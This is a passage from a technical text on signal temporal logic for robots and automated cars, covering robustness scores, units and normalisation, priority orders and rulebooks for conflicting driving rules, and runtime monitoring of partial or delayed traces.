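These rules extend the minimum and maximum rules from the goal tree over time, treating "always" as an AND over moments and "eventually" as an OR. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (Koll, Rosulek and Abbas, 2026) says they are still the most common choice for testing and monitoring.

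A formula holds if its robustness is positive and fails if it is negative. Zero is inconclusive, because the formula's negation then has zero robustness too. Donzé and Maler restate a theorem of Fainekos and Pappas, which guarantees that if the robustness is r, the verdict stays the same as long as every f(x) in the formula changes by less than |r| at every moment.

The guarantee is conservative because the recursive rules can underestimate how much disturbance a signal tolerates. For example, no sensor error can make the statement "the distance is at least 1.0 m or less than 1.0 m" false, but at a reading of 0.9 m the rules give it a robustness of only max(−0.1, 0.1) = 0.1.

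### Two goals on one trace

As the rover passes the bricks, its software records its distance from them and its speed once a second. Goal A is to stay at least 0.8 m away, G(d ≥ 0.8). Goal B is the slowing-down goal, G(d < 1.0 ⇒ F[0,2] v ≤ 0.5). The implication in goal B means "not closer than 1.0 m, or slow within 2 s", so its score at each moment is the higher of the scores for those two parts.

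| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d (m) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Speed v (m/s) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Goal A: d − 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | **0.1** | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Not closer than 1.0 m: d − 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Slow: 0.5 − v | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Slow within 2 s: maximum of the row above over the next 2 s | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
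| Goal B: higher of "not closer" and "slow within 2 s" | 1.0 | 0.4 | **0.1** | **0.1** | 0.5 |

"Always" takes the minimum of a row, so both goals have a robustness of 0.1. (The two-second windows starting at 3 s and 4 s run past the end of the trace, but further readings couldn't lower those maxima, so the 0.1 at 2 s would remain the lowest value.) *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate* (2026) points out that a live monitor can't compute the full score of a formula with a future window until the window has passed. Live monitors therefore need other methods for incomplete traces.

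The readings don't cover what happens between them. At 0.8 m/s, the rover could move 0.8 m closer to something in the second before the next reading, far more than the 0.1 m margin. Fainekos and Pappas worked out that samples are enough when, roughly, the signal cannot change between consecutive samples by more than the robustness computed from the samples. With ten readings a second, the rover would cover only 8 cm between readings at the same speed. If the lowest of those readings were still 0.9 m, the rover would have stayed more than 0.8 m from the stationary bricks throughout.

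### Margins in different units

Goal A's 0.1 is a distance, the 10 cm the rover had to spare. Goal B's 0.1 at 2 s is a speed, because the rover slowed to 0.4 m/s and the limit was 0.5 m/s. At 3 s it is both, because the distance margin is 0.1 m and the speed margin is 0.1 m/s. The program compares metres with metres per second to compute every value in Goal B's row.

The result therefore depends on the choice of units. With speed in kilometres per hour, the margin of 0.1 m/s becomes 0.36 km/h, so goal B's robustness rises from 0.1 to 0.36 even though the rover's behaviour is the same. The verdict doesn't change, because multiplying a margin by a positive number can't change its sign. But software that monitors whichever goal has the lowest robustness would now monitor goal A.

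The combined number also doesn't show which measurement matters. With the speeds in the table, goal B would still hold if each distance reading were wrong by up to 0.4 m, but a speed error slightly above 0.1 m/s at 4 s would violate it.

The usual remedy is normalisation, dividing each margin by a scale for that quantity. The scale can be the range of values the engineers expect. If that range is 2 m for distance and 1 m/s for speed, goal A scores 0.05 and goal B scores 0.1, so goal A looks closer to failure. The scale can also be the sensor's typical error. If that error is 0.02 m for distance and 0.05 m/s for speed, goal A scores 5 and goal B scores 2, so goal B looks closer to failure.

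Sensor error is the better scale for judging how far to trust a verdict, because Donzé and Maler's guarantee then means that goal B's verdict holds as long as every reading is off by less than two typical errors. Scores on this scale are a poor measure of danger, though, because a more accurate range sensor would raise goal A's score without moving the rover any further from the bricks. Normalisation also discards the physical units, so the engineers need to keep the original margins too.

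Nobody has a general rule for choosing the scales. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, built a motion planner for cars with 12 STL specifications on matters as different as collisions, speed limits and punctuality. They ranked the specifications by priority, so they didn't need to weigh punctuality against collisions. They still had to set cost limits by hand to suit the different ranges of the predicates, and they left normalisation to future work.

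### What the minimum and maximum hide

Goal A's robustness depends only on the worst reading, so the rover would also have scored 0.1 if it had spent all five seconds at 0.9 m from the bricks. "Eventually" has the opposite fault, because it counts only the best reading. A rover that drops to 0.4 m/s for an instant and then speeds up scores the same on goal B as one that stays at 0.4 m/s.

Halder and colleagues found this to be a problem in planning. In their example, a car has to leave its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle. One planned path returns to the lane and another never does, but both go equally far over the line at their worst point, so standard robustness can't distinguish them.

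Averaging the margins distinguishes the two rovers. The five margins for goal A average 0.58 m, compared with 0.1 m for the rover that stays at 0.9 m throughout. But a plain average can be positive even when the goal is violated. If the reading at 2 s had been 0.7 m, the goal would have failed, yet the average would still be 0.54 m. Measures such as the one in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) avoid this by staying negative whenever the goal is violated. A simple way to do this is to count every moment without a violation as zero before averaging, which in this case gives −0.1/5, or −0.02 m. This score moves closer to zero as the trace gets longer, so over an hour of readings the same violation would score about −0.00003 m.

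Averaging also loses the guarantee about noise, since an average of 0.58 m doesn't mean that the rover could tolerate errors of 0.58 m. If a formula has several parts, the measure averages across them as well as over time. Halder and colleagues describe two specifications joined by "and", one violated by 100 and the other satisfied by 0.1. One of the averaged measures scores the pair at −50, half the actual violation.

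Averages over many runs can mislead in a similar way. A controller that meets a goal by 0.1 in all ten runs has an average robustness of 0.1, while one that fails eight times by 0.1 and succeeds twice by 2.0 averages 0.32. For this reason, Bozkurt and colleagues train to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula rather than the expected robustness.

Another option is to add up the violations, which can reverse a ranking based on the worst one. Suppose rovers must stay at least 0.8 m from a post. A rover that passes at 0.5 m for one reading has a larger worst violation than one that stays at 0.7 m for ten readings (0.3 m against 0.1 m), but a smaller sum (0.3 m against 1.0 m). *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 19 formalised driving objectives, offers both versions for the distance between vehicles. The worst value seems right for a hard limit that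 protects people, while a sum suits harms that build up, such as noise or discomfort.

Chang and colleagues also found that a predicate can itself lose information. Their rule about staying on the road measures how much of the car's area is outside the drivable region. This area stops growing once the whole car is off the road, so they added a term for the car's distance from the road.

### Measuring the time to spare

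None of these numbers measures how much time the rover had to spare in meeting goal B. The rover came within 1.0 m at 2 s and was slow enough at 4 s, exactly on the deadline, so a delay of one more second would have broken the goal. If it had reached 0.4 m/s at 3 s, it would have had a second to spare, but the robustness would still have been 0.1.

Donzé and Maler illustrate the same problem with three signals that must each become positive within a set interval. One is positive for much of the interval, one has only a brief spike, and one almost misses the deadline. All three reach the same peak, so they get the same score. Donzé and Maler introduced time robustness to distinguish such signals. It measures how far events can shift earlier or later before the verdict changes. For goal B's response to the bricks, the margin against delay is zero.

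Time robustness doesn't measure depth, so a rover that slows to 0.49 m/s and one that stops completely get the same score if they do so at the same moment. Donzé and Maler therefore also define a combined measure, which gives the time robustness for each margin that an engineer might require. This measure covers both time and depth, but it is a curve, so if the curves for two runs cross, neither run is better overall. Halder and colleagues, who reviewed planners based on STL, knew of none that optimises this measure.

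Their own measure is a single number that combines the depth of a violation with its duration as a share of the planning period. It distinguishes a car that returns to its lane from one that doesn't. It needs a weight to set how much depth counts against duration, so the problem of units recurs, this time between metres and seconds. Akazaki and Hasuo (2015), in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification*, combine space and time by averaging inside the temporal operators. They use the result to search for inputs that make a simulated system fail.

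Unlike planners and search programs, which usually need one number to optimise, a monitor can use several measures, so there is little reason to choose just one for the rover. The rover's software can take the verdict from standard robustness and also record the smallest distance in metres, the time spent below 1.0 m and the time left before each deadline.

### A traffic rule as a formula

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), translated German motorway rules into MTL. One rule, based on the German Road Traffic Regulation and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, requires a car to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. But if another driver cuts in, the gap can become too short through no fault of the car behind. Maierhofer and colleagues give that car a fixed time, t_c, to restore the gap. With "ego" for the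 autonomous car and "o" for the other vehicle, the formula is

G( same_lane(ego, o) ∧ in_front(ego, o) ∧ ¬O[0,t_c]( cut_in(o, ego) ∧ P ¬cut_in(o, ego) ) ⇒ safe_distance(ego, o) )

O means "at some point in the past" and P means "at the previous moment". The inner bracket is true at the start of a cut-in, when the other vehicle is cutting in but was not a moment before. The whole formula requires a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle began to cut in during the last t_c seconds. Since O and P refer only to the past, a monitor can check the condition at each moment without waiting for later readings.

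Halder and colleagues use a version of this rule in STL, with a recovery time of two seconds (ten steps of 0.2 s). There, safe_distance can be a margin in metres. Suppose the autonomous car is travelling at 30 m/s behind a vehicle at 25 m/s, both can brake at 8 m/s², and the car takes half a second to react. The car travels 15 m before it starts braking and about 56 m while braking, and the vehicle ahead takes about 39 m to stop. The safe gap is the car's total stopping distance minus that of the vehicle ahead, or about 32 m, so an actual gap of 40 m gives a robustness of about 8 m.

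Most of the work of specifying a rule comes before writing the formula. Maierhofer and colleagues began with statutes and court decisions, then wrote a precise version of each rule in ordinary language, which lawyers could check. They then defined the predicates and combined them, and evaluated the finished rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. The wording step is worthwhile because, as Halder and colleagues note, user studies have cast doubt on how easily people can interpret STL formulas.

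STL can also describe the situations in which a rule matters. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses a common template to formalise dangerous motorway situations described in an international standard.

### What STL cannot express

Predicates in basic STL use values from a single moment. "The rover is slower than it was two seconds ago" compares two moments, so it isn't a valid predicate, as Donzé and Maler acknowledge. The simplest fix is to add the speed from two seconds ago to the state vector. Basic STL also can't express goals about a signal's long-run tendency. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that decays towards zero for ever without reaching it. "Eventually zero or less" is false for this signal, even though an engineer might be satisfied with its behaviour. For a machine, a goal with a small tolerance and a deadline usually expresses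 what the engineer wants.

Other goals, such as "The rover slows down in 99% of encounters", concern more than one trace, whereas an STL formula is true or false of a single trace. Tumova and colleagues describe probabilistic extensions for systems with uncertain states. Checking one recorded trace against an STL formula takes a finite calculation, but they point out that verification against STL is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can always determine whether every possible behaviour of a system satisfies a formula.

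"The rover can always stop in time" is harder to express as a property of a trace, because it concerns what the rover could do and a trace records only what it did. Branching-time logics, which describe trees of possible futures, can express such a goal directly. Engineers who use STL can instead calculate the distance to spare from the rover's current state (the gap minus the stopping distance minus 0.8 m) and require that it never fall below zero. The calculation fits in one predicate, but the monitor needs a measured or assumed value for the rover's grip on the ground.

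## Deciding between goals that conflict

A car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle on a road with a solid centre line. The car has three goals: to avoid collisions, to make progress, and to stay on its own side of the line. All three are reasonable, but there isn't enough room to pass inside the lane, so the car can't meet them all. With a score of 1 for a goal it meets and 0 for a goal it fails, its options look like this:

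| Option | No collision | Progress | Behind the line | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the line | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Wait | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Squeeze past and scrape the vehicle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

The minimum gives the correct verdict, since each option fails a goal, but it doesn't help the car choose. The average doesn't help either, and its verdict is misleading because a score of 0.67 would pass the usual threshold of 0.5 even though one goal has failed completely.

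### Weights and strict priority

Engineers can give the goals unequal weights. With weights of 0.6 for avoiding collisions, 0.3 for progress and 0.1 for not crossing the line, crossing it scores 0.9, waiting 0.7 and scraping past 0.4, which seems the right order. But if the collision score is refined so that a light scrape gets 0.6 instead of 0, scraping past scores 0.76 and beats waiting, because success on the minor goals offsets a partial failure on the major one.

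Strict priority, or lexicographic order, prevents this. The software compares options on the most important goal first, and on the next goal only if they tie, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. If avoiding collisions comes first and progress second, the software chooses to cross the line without needing any weights.

But measured quantities almost never tie. Halder and colleagues give the example of two options with violations of [3.005, 100] and [3.006, 2], where lower numbers are better. The first option is chosen because its first number is 0.001 lower, and the difference between 100 and 2 is ignored. If the first number were the shortfall in following distance in metres and the second were the excess over the speed limit in km/h, the car would drive 100 km/h over the limit instead of 2 km/h over to reduce the shortfall by one millimetre.

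Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (*Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, 2025) instead put the weights inside the minimum. Each weight multiplies one goal's robustness without changing its sign, so behaviour that violates the whole formula never ranks above behaviour that satisfies it, even if the people whose preferences set the weights would have chosen the violation. In the broken-down vehicle example, though, every option violates the formula, so the choice again depends on the weights.

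### Rulebooks

A strict ranking also makes engineers rank every pair of goals, even when nobody has a firm view about which matters more. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a more flexible structure, developed at the self-driving company nuTonomy. In a rulebook, each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, with 0 for full compliance. The rules are ranked by importance, but the ranking can be incomplete. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that two rules may be comparable (one has priority), equivalent (they have the same rank) or incomparable (the rulebook leaves their priority open).

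Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. Censi and colleagues apply this definition to a car with an obstacle ahead and four possible paths. Path a ends at the obstacle, b squeezes past it inside the lane, and c and d leave the lane to pass at a proper distance. Path d is longer than c. The top rule is to get past the obstacle, and the bottom rule is to keep the path short. The rules for staying in the lane and keeping a proper distance rank between these two, and neither has priority over the other. Under this ranking, a is the worst path and c is better than d, but b cannot be ranked against c or d.

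Censi and colleagues regard such gaps as useful freedom for developers, who can fill them in later. Path b is best if lane keeping outranks clearance, and path c is best if clearance outranks lane keeping. The researchers prove that adding a missing priority, or a new rule at the very bottom, never reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook, although adding a rule higher up can.

They also advise engineers to write each rule with its violation in mind. Slowing down does not improve the score of a car already over the limit if the speed rule scores only 0 or 1, but it does if the rule multiplies the time over the limit by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to the body.

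### Testing priorities against people and simulated cars

Chang and colleagues built ScenicRules around a rulebook of 19 rules. Because these rules allow more than 10³⁵ possible orders, the team sorted them into seven groups and ranked the groups. By default, safety-critical rules such as avoiding collisions come first, followed by road compliance, safety-enhancing rules, predictability to other road users, and precautions. Progress and passenger comfort come last.

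Chang and colleagues checked this order against a dataset of 92 scenarios in which people had compared pairs of trajectories. The rulebook matched the consensus on 80.9% of pairs, close to the 82.3% for a random forest, a statistical model trained on such comparisons, and about 84% for the typical annotator. But limitations in the data forced them to leave out progress and comfort, so they could not test whether people would cross a line to get past an obstruction.

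Letting the order of the rules vary by scenario raised agreement with annotators to about 86%. Some gain was to be expected, since the search fitted each order to that scenario's own labels. One change is still informative, because when pedestrians walked up close to the car, the default order favoured swerving to restore clearance, while most annotators wanted the car to hold its course. The wording of a rule also mattered. Checking only whether the car's centre was on the correct side of the road, instead of its whole body, changed the preferred trajectory in 69 pairs.

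Chang and colleagues then tested two driving agents in simulation: a conventional planner that follows a given path, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). They used 200 common traffic scenarios and 27 near-accidents reconstructed from Californian collision reports, with 30 runs of each. In scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, the planner broke at least one rule in 76.6% of common-scenario runs and 99.3% of near-accident runs. The trained policy did so in 96.9% and 96.5%, respectively.

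Those last two figures are similar, but the rules the planner broke were more important. Chang and colleagues computed an error value in which a broken rule counts 2ᵐ if m rules rank below it, rescaled so that breaking every rule gives 1. In these near-accidents, it averaged 0.47 for the planner and 0.25 for the trained policy. The percentages are not failure rates for ordinary driving, because the test software used the results of earlier runs to search for speeds and distances that would cause violations.

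### Planning the smallest violation

Halder and colleagues' planner is meant for situations where no path meets every goal, and it chooses a path by ranking the goals in strict priority. A goal's violation is zero if its STL formula holds, and otherwise the size of its negative robustness. The planner sorts each violation into one of a few intervals and keeps only the interval's number. Paths in the same interval for one goal tie, and the next goal in the ranking decides between them, so most trivial gains on a higher-priority goal no longer matter.

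The planner then writes the interval numbers side by side as the binary digits of a single number, with the most important goal first. In their example of a broken-down vehicle, collision gets one digit, progress three and lane keeping two:

| Path | Collision | Progress | Lane | Binary | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 001 01 | 5 |
| Passes and never returns | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 001 11 | 7 |
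| Stays in the lane, with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 101 00 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 100 00 | 48 |

The path with the lowest score is always the best one under strict priority, so an ordinary solver can search for it. The solver makes up to 1,000 random variations of a sequence of steering and acceleration commands, simulates and scores each one, and shifts the sequence towards the best. It does this 20 times with smaller and smaller variations.

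Halder and colleagues tested the planner on 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a set of benchmark problems for motion planning. It took 0.38 s on average. The standard method, which optimises one goal at a time while holding the results for higher goals fixed, took 4.9 s and found no solution in 51.3% of scenarios. When it found one, the two methods did almost equally well. Halder and colleagues' planner is still too slow for live use in this set-up, where the car is supposed to replan every 0.2 s, and they have not yet tested it on a real vehicle.

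The intervals also have edges. If one happens to fall between 3.005 and 3.006, the trivial gain decides after all. And wide intervals discard differences that matter. In the tests, the collision goal had a single interval, so a scrape and a full-speed crash cost the same. If a collision became unavoidable, the planner would choose between crashes by the next goal on its list, which is to make way for ambulances. (Halder and colleagues note that other divisions are possible, and the kinetic energy of the impact would be an obvious basis for one.)

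Giving the goals very unequal weights is a faster alternative. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, sort driving rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency) whose penalties differ by orders of magnitude. Their controller replans ten times a second, with a median computing time of 28 ms. But a large enough gain in comfort can still outweigh a small safety violation, so they say the method favours higher-priority rules without guaranteeing that they come first.

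In 150 scenarios from Waymo's driving data, the controller's average compliance with 16 safety and regulatory rules was only 0.04 percentage points below that of the recorded human drivers. But an average over 16 rules, like one over three goals, can hide a failure on one of them. The controller's compliance was 2.3 points lower than the human drivers' for speed limits and 2.1 points lower for staying on the drivable surface.

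### Turning a weighted goal tree into a reward

*GO4RES* (Chan, Zilberman and Cheng, 2026) uses weights to generate the reward function that a machine learns from. A developer writes a weight on each branch of a goal tree, and a program combines the leaf scores, using a weighted sum at each AND node and the minimum or maximum at each OR node. To change a priority, the developer edits a number in the diagram and runs the program again. Training on the same score that a monitor later checks has its own dangers.

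Their main example is a rover that learns to park. Lower scores are better, and the four goals under the root are to park accurately (weight 1), avoid collisions (3), finish quickly (1) and find a space with enough room for disabled parking (0.5). Collision avoidance appears to dominate. But half of its weight goes to the bumper sensor and half to the distance from objects, and a further weight of 0.3 caps the distance part. The worst possible collision therefore costs

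(3 / 5.5) × (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.35

A rover that avoids all contact but parks as badly and slowly as possible scores at least 2/5.5, or about 0.36. The reward function ranks it below a rover that crashes and then parks perfectly.

The weight of 0.3 is meant to reduce reliance on the rover's laser sensor, for instance in fog, but it tends to increase that reliance because the OR node takes the minimum. Suppose the laser puts the nearest object at half its range and the radar puts it at a tenth. The terms are 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for the laser and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for the radar, so the node outputs 0.15 and the radar's warning has no effect.

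Chan and colleagues also take the formula that engineers used to evolve an antenna for a NASA mission and rebuild it as a goal tree. Both demonstrations show that the program can construct a reward function whose terms a reader can trace to goals. Neither includes training, so there is no evidence yet that a rover would learn to park with this reward, or that developers who use the method make fewer mistakes. Still, the traceability makes faults like these two fairly easy to find.

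### Who sets the order

Chan and colleagues leave the weights to the developer. *Providentia* (Bowers, Fredericks and colleagues, 2019) searches for them automatically with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate weights and keeps those that do best in simulation. The resulting weights beat hand-picked ones on a data-mirroring network and a robot vacuum cleaner. The formula used to score the candidates has weights of its own, which a second search adjusts, but someone still has to decide what counts as doing well.

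Published priority orders differ even on whether a car should pass a broken-down vehicle. In the three-goal example from Halder and colleagues, progress outranks lane keeping, so the car passes. In the list of 12 goals they used for testing, lane keeping is sixth and keeping to the schedule is last, so the car would wait. It would also wait under the default order in ScenicRules if passing meant driving on the wrong side of the road. Chang and colleagues offer that order only as a baseline for users to change. *DriveCombo* (2026), a benchmark of questions about conflicting traffic rules, uses a nine-level order in which road markings outrank "emergency exceptions", and it counts any answer based on a different order as wrong.

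Censi and colleagues think national regulation should ideally set the priorities, after public debate, with developers settling only what it leaves open. One of their examples suggests why. When a car can't avoid a collision, their rulebook can make it more important to avoid a collision that would be the car's fault than one that others cause. The car then hits an obstacle in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle. That may well be the better outcome, but the rulebook ranks the collisions by liability rather than injuries, and a manufacturer has a financial interest in putting liability first. Surveys of drivers can inform such a decision but can't authorise it, because the people at risk include pedestrians and oncoming drivers who never agreed to the ranking.

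### Reporting a justified breach

If the law lets a driver cross a solid line to pass an obstruction, the formula should include that exception, just as it should include the grace period after another driver cuts in, and the monitor should report "satisfied". But engineers can't write every exception in advance. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes early work in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, which treats laws as obligations that a driver can sometimes violate with justification. On that view, the car did break the rule, so the monitor should report "violated" and record the justification separately.

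The controller built by Hajieghrary and colleagues supplies part of such a record, because it logs the size of each rule's violation in every planning cycle. An engineer can see, for example, that the car was 1.2 m over the line for four seconds. To judge whether that violation was necessary, the engineer also needs the best option that the car rejected. In the example from Halder and colleagues, the record would show costs of [0, 1, 1] for passing and [0, 5, 0] for staying in the lane, which anyone can check against the agreed order. The record should also include how the car interpreted the scene. If it misclassified a vehicle waiting at a red light as broken down, the violation was a mistake even though the costs were compared correctly.

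Halder and colleagues want a safety operator or an automated checker to approve each deliberate breach, and the vehicle to perform a fail-safe manoeuvre if the breach isn't approved. An operator can't review a new plan every 0.2 s, so people would have to approve types of breach beforehand, such as crossing an empty oncoming lane at low speed.

The record should also show who caused the breach. When a worker steps to within 0.7 m of the construction-site rover, the 0.8 m goal fails, but the rover is not at fault. Chang and colleagues suggest a similar distinction after their finding about pedestrians. The count should still include excused breaches. If the software relabelled them as "satisfied", a car that crossed the same solid line forty times a day to pass delivery vans would have the same record as one that never crossed it, and nobody would know to change the first car's route.

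## Computing and predicting verdicts during operation

When the rover comes within 1.0 m of the bricks at second 2, it has until second 4 to slow to 0.5 m/s. A monitor has only the trace so far, so at second 2 it can't determine whether the rover will meet this goal.

### Satisfied, violated or undecided

The standard solution is to judge a partial trace by all the ways it could continue. The verdict is satisfied if the goal holds in every continuation, violated if it fails in every continuation, and undecided otherwise. At second 2, the verdict on whether the rover slows down in time is undecided. By second 4 it is either satisfied or violated, and later readings can't change it.

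When a run has no end, some goals can receive only one of the two definite verdicts. A single reading of 0.79 m refutes "never closer than 0.8 m", but no number of good readings confirms it, because the next one might be bad. Arrival confirms "eventually arrive", but no finite trace refutes it, because the rover could still arrive later. A goal such as "keep returning to the charger for ever" can't receive either verdict, since any finite trace could continue with endless visits or with none.

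Theorists call a goal monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation of the trace would settle whether the goal is met. The distance and arrival goals are monitorable, but the charger goal is not. This criterion is too weak for engineers because "eventually arrive" satisfies it, even though its monitor can never report the failure that the site manager cares about. Adding a deadline solves this problem. "Arrive within 20 minutes" has a definite verdict after 20 minutes at the latest, and "stay at least 0.8 m away during this trip" has one when the trip ends. However, someone must choose the deadline, and a rover that arrives after 21 minutes has then failed.

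### Reporting a range of possible scores

If every temporal operator in an STL formula has a time limit, the formula has a length, which is the stretch of trace needed to evaluate it. A predicate has length zero, an "and" or "or" is as long as its longer part, and a temporal operator adds the end of its interval to the length of the formula inside it. "Slow at some point in the next two seconds" therefore has a length of 2 s, and the stricter F[0,2] G[0,3] v ≤ 0.5 has a length of 5 s. At ten readings a second, the monitor has to keep the last 21 readings for the first formula and the last 51 for the second.

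While the window is open, the monitor can report the range that must contain the final score. The score for second 2 is the highest of the distance margin at second 2, which is −0.1, and the speed margins at seconds 2, 3 and 4.

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Speed margin | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.5 | undecided |
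| 3 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 | undecided |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | satisfied |

The final score will be at least −0.1, because the distance margin already guarantees that much, and at most 0.5, because a rover that stops completely has a speed margin of 0.5. The verdict is "satisfied" if the whole range is above zero, "violated" if the whole range is below zero, and "undecided" otherwise. If the rover had slowed to 0.3 m/s at second 3, the range would have been 0.2 to 0.5, and the verdict would have been "satisfied" a second earlier, before the exact score was known.

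The monitor can update a maximum like this by keeping a short list of candidates instead of searching the whole window at every reading. When a new speed margin arrives, the monitor deletes every older margin on the list that is no higher, because the new one will stay in the window longer. It also deletes any margin that has left the window, and the oldest margin remaining is the maximum. As the rover passes the bricks, each margin is at least as high as the one before, so the list never has more than one entry. The monitor adds each margin to the list once and deletes it once, so the average work per reading stays the same however long the window is.

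The goal must hold at every moment, so its score is the lowest over all moments. For the moments whose windows have closed, the monitor needs to keep only the lowest score, however long the run. It combines this with the ranges for the moments still open. The top of the resulting range can fall but never rise. For the goal of staying 0.8 m away, it falls from 1.2 to 0.6 to 0.1 m over the first three readings and then stays there. Fisman and Sudit (2025) point out in *Runtime Consultants* that, for infinite runs in general, the best score that some continuation can reach never increases as the trace grows. The bottom of the range is less useful. On an endless run it stays at −0.8 m because the rover could always hit something later.

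The range narrows sooner if the monitor excludes physically impossible continuations. Suppose the rover is moving at 1.8 m/s at second 3, and wet clay limits its deceleration to 1 m/s². It can't be slower than 0.8 m/s at second 4, so the monitor can report a violation a second before the deadline. If the true limit is 2 m/s², this verdict is wrong, because the rover could still have stopped in time.

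### Goals about the past

A monitor can check a formula about the past, such as the motorway rule on cut-ins, without waiting for later readings. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, restrict their monitors to such formulas partly for this reason. Engineers can rewrite the slowing-down goal in the same way: if the rover was closer than 1.0 m two seconds ago, it has been slow at least once since then. With O for "at some point in the past", this is

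G( O[2,2] d < 1.0 ⇒ O[0,2] v ≤ 0.5 )

The rewritten formula is never undecided, but its monitor doesn't detect violations any sooner. If the rover fails to slow down, both monitors report the violation at second 4. Success can even be reported later. If the rover slows at second 3, the monitor for the original formula can immediately report success for second 2, while the monitor for the rewritten formula doesn't evaluate second 2 until second 4. The rewrite mostly benefits the rest of the rover's software, which gets a yes or no ten times a second and needs no policy for undecided verdicts.

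### Late and missing readings

These calculations assume that every reading arrives on time and in order. Suppose the range sensor drops out for half a second while the rover drives at up to 0.8 m/s, and the sensor measures 0.95 m to a post both just before and just after the gap. The rover could have driven 0.2 m towards the post and 0.2 m back in that time, so it may have come as close as 0.75 m. The verdict for that half second is undecided, and no later reading will settle it. A monitor that fills the gap with the last good value reports "satisfied" even though the rover may have violated the requirement.

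Network delays can cause false alarms. Suppose the rover has 2 s to slow to 0.5 m/s and does so after 1.9 s. If the reading takes 0.3 s to arrive, a monitor that uses arrival times will report a violation. The sensors therefore have to timestamp each reading when they take it, using synchronized clocks, and the monitor has to wait for the slowest message before it evaluates a time window. If messages can take up to 0.3 s, the monitor reports a violation of the two-second goal after 2.3 s.

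Memory is rarely a problem for goals that span only seconds, but longer goals can cover many readings. At ten readings per second, a goal about the lowest battery charge in the past 24 hours covers 864,000 of them. The monitor can instead store the minimum for each minute, which takes 1,440 numbers. This makes the start of the 24-hour window uncertain by up to a minute, which hardly matters for a battery.

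### GoalDSL, a tool for checking goals on live messages

*Defining a Domain-Specific Language for Behavior Verification of Cyber–Physical Applications* (Panayiotou, Tsardoulias and colleagues, 2025) describes GoalDSL, a tool that turns written goals into a running monitor. It is for systems whose devices communicate through a message broker, a program that passes messages between devices under named topics. For example, a temperature sensor might publish its readings under "bedroom.temperature", and any program that subscribes to that topic receives them.

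The user first describes each device or program as an entity, with a topic and a list of attributes. For the rover, one entity could be the range sensor, with the attribute "distance". The user then writes goals about those attributes. A goal might succeed when an attribute changes, when a condition on several entities comes true, or when a robot reaches a position or follows a path closely enough. Conditions can use the mean, minimum, maximum or spread of recent values. The user can also set time limits on goals and group them, requiring that all, some or none of the goals in a group succeed. From this description, GoalDSL generates a Python program that subscribes to the topics and checks the goals as messages arrive.

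A scenario collects several goals, gives each a weight, and lists "fatal" conditions that end the run. In one scenario, robots must operate a set of keypads. Setting any keypad correctly has a weight of 0.1, setting all of them correctly 0.2, and doing so in step 0.7. A crash, an alarm or a five-minute timeout is fatal, so crashes don't enter the weighted sum. The rover's 0.8 m limit could also be a fatal condition, but ending the run after a breach suits a competition better than a building site, where the rover still needs a monitor afterwards.

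Panayiotou and colleagues evaluated GoalDSL in a three-week competition for teams of four undergraduate engineers. They count 43 use cases, but their tables list 42: 19 programming exercises, 14 automation tasks for homes and cities, and nine tasks with simulated robots. The students wrote the applications, and GoalDSL checked and scored them. The smallest model had a total of two entities and goals. The largest had 39, and its robot had to get past cars, pedestrians and red lights to reach a shopping mall.

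These cases show that the language can express quite varied goals and that the generated programs run. They are weaker evidence of how easy goals are to write, because the organisers wrote them all. Panayiotou and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare GoalDSL with hand-written monitors or measure its delay, memory use or behaviour under heavy load. The tool also gives users little help in finding out why a complicated goal failed. It relies on the broker to handle lost, late and out-of-order messages. Delays could matter when three robots must operate switches within half a second of one another, since a delay of 0.3 s on one message uses up most of the tolerance.

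### Forecasting the rest of the trace

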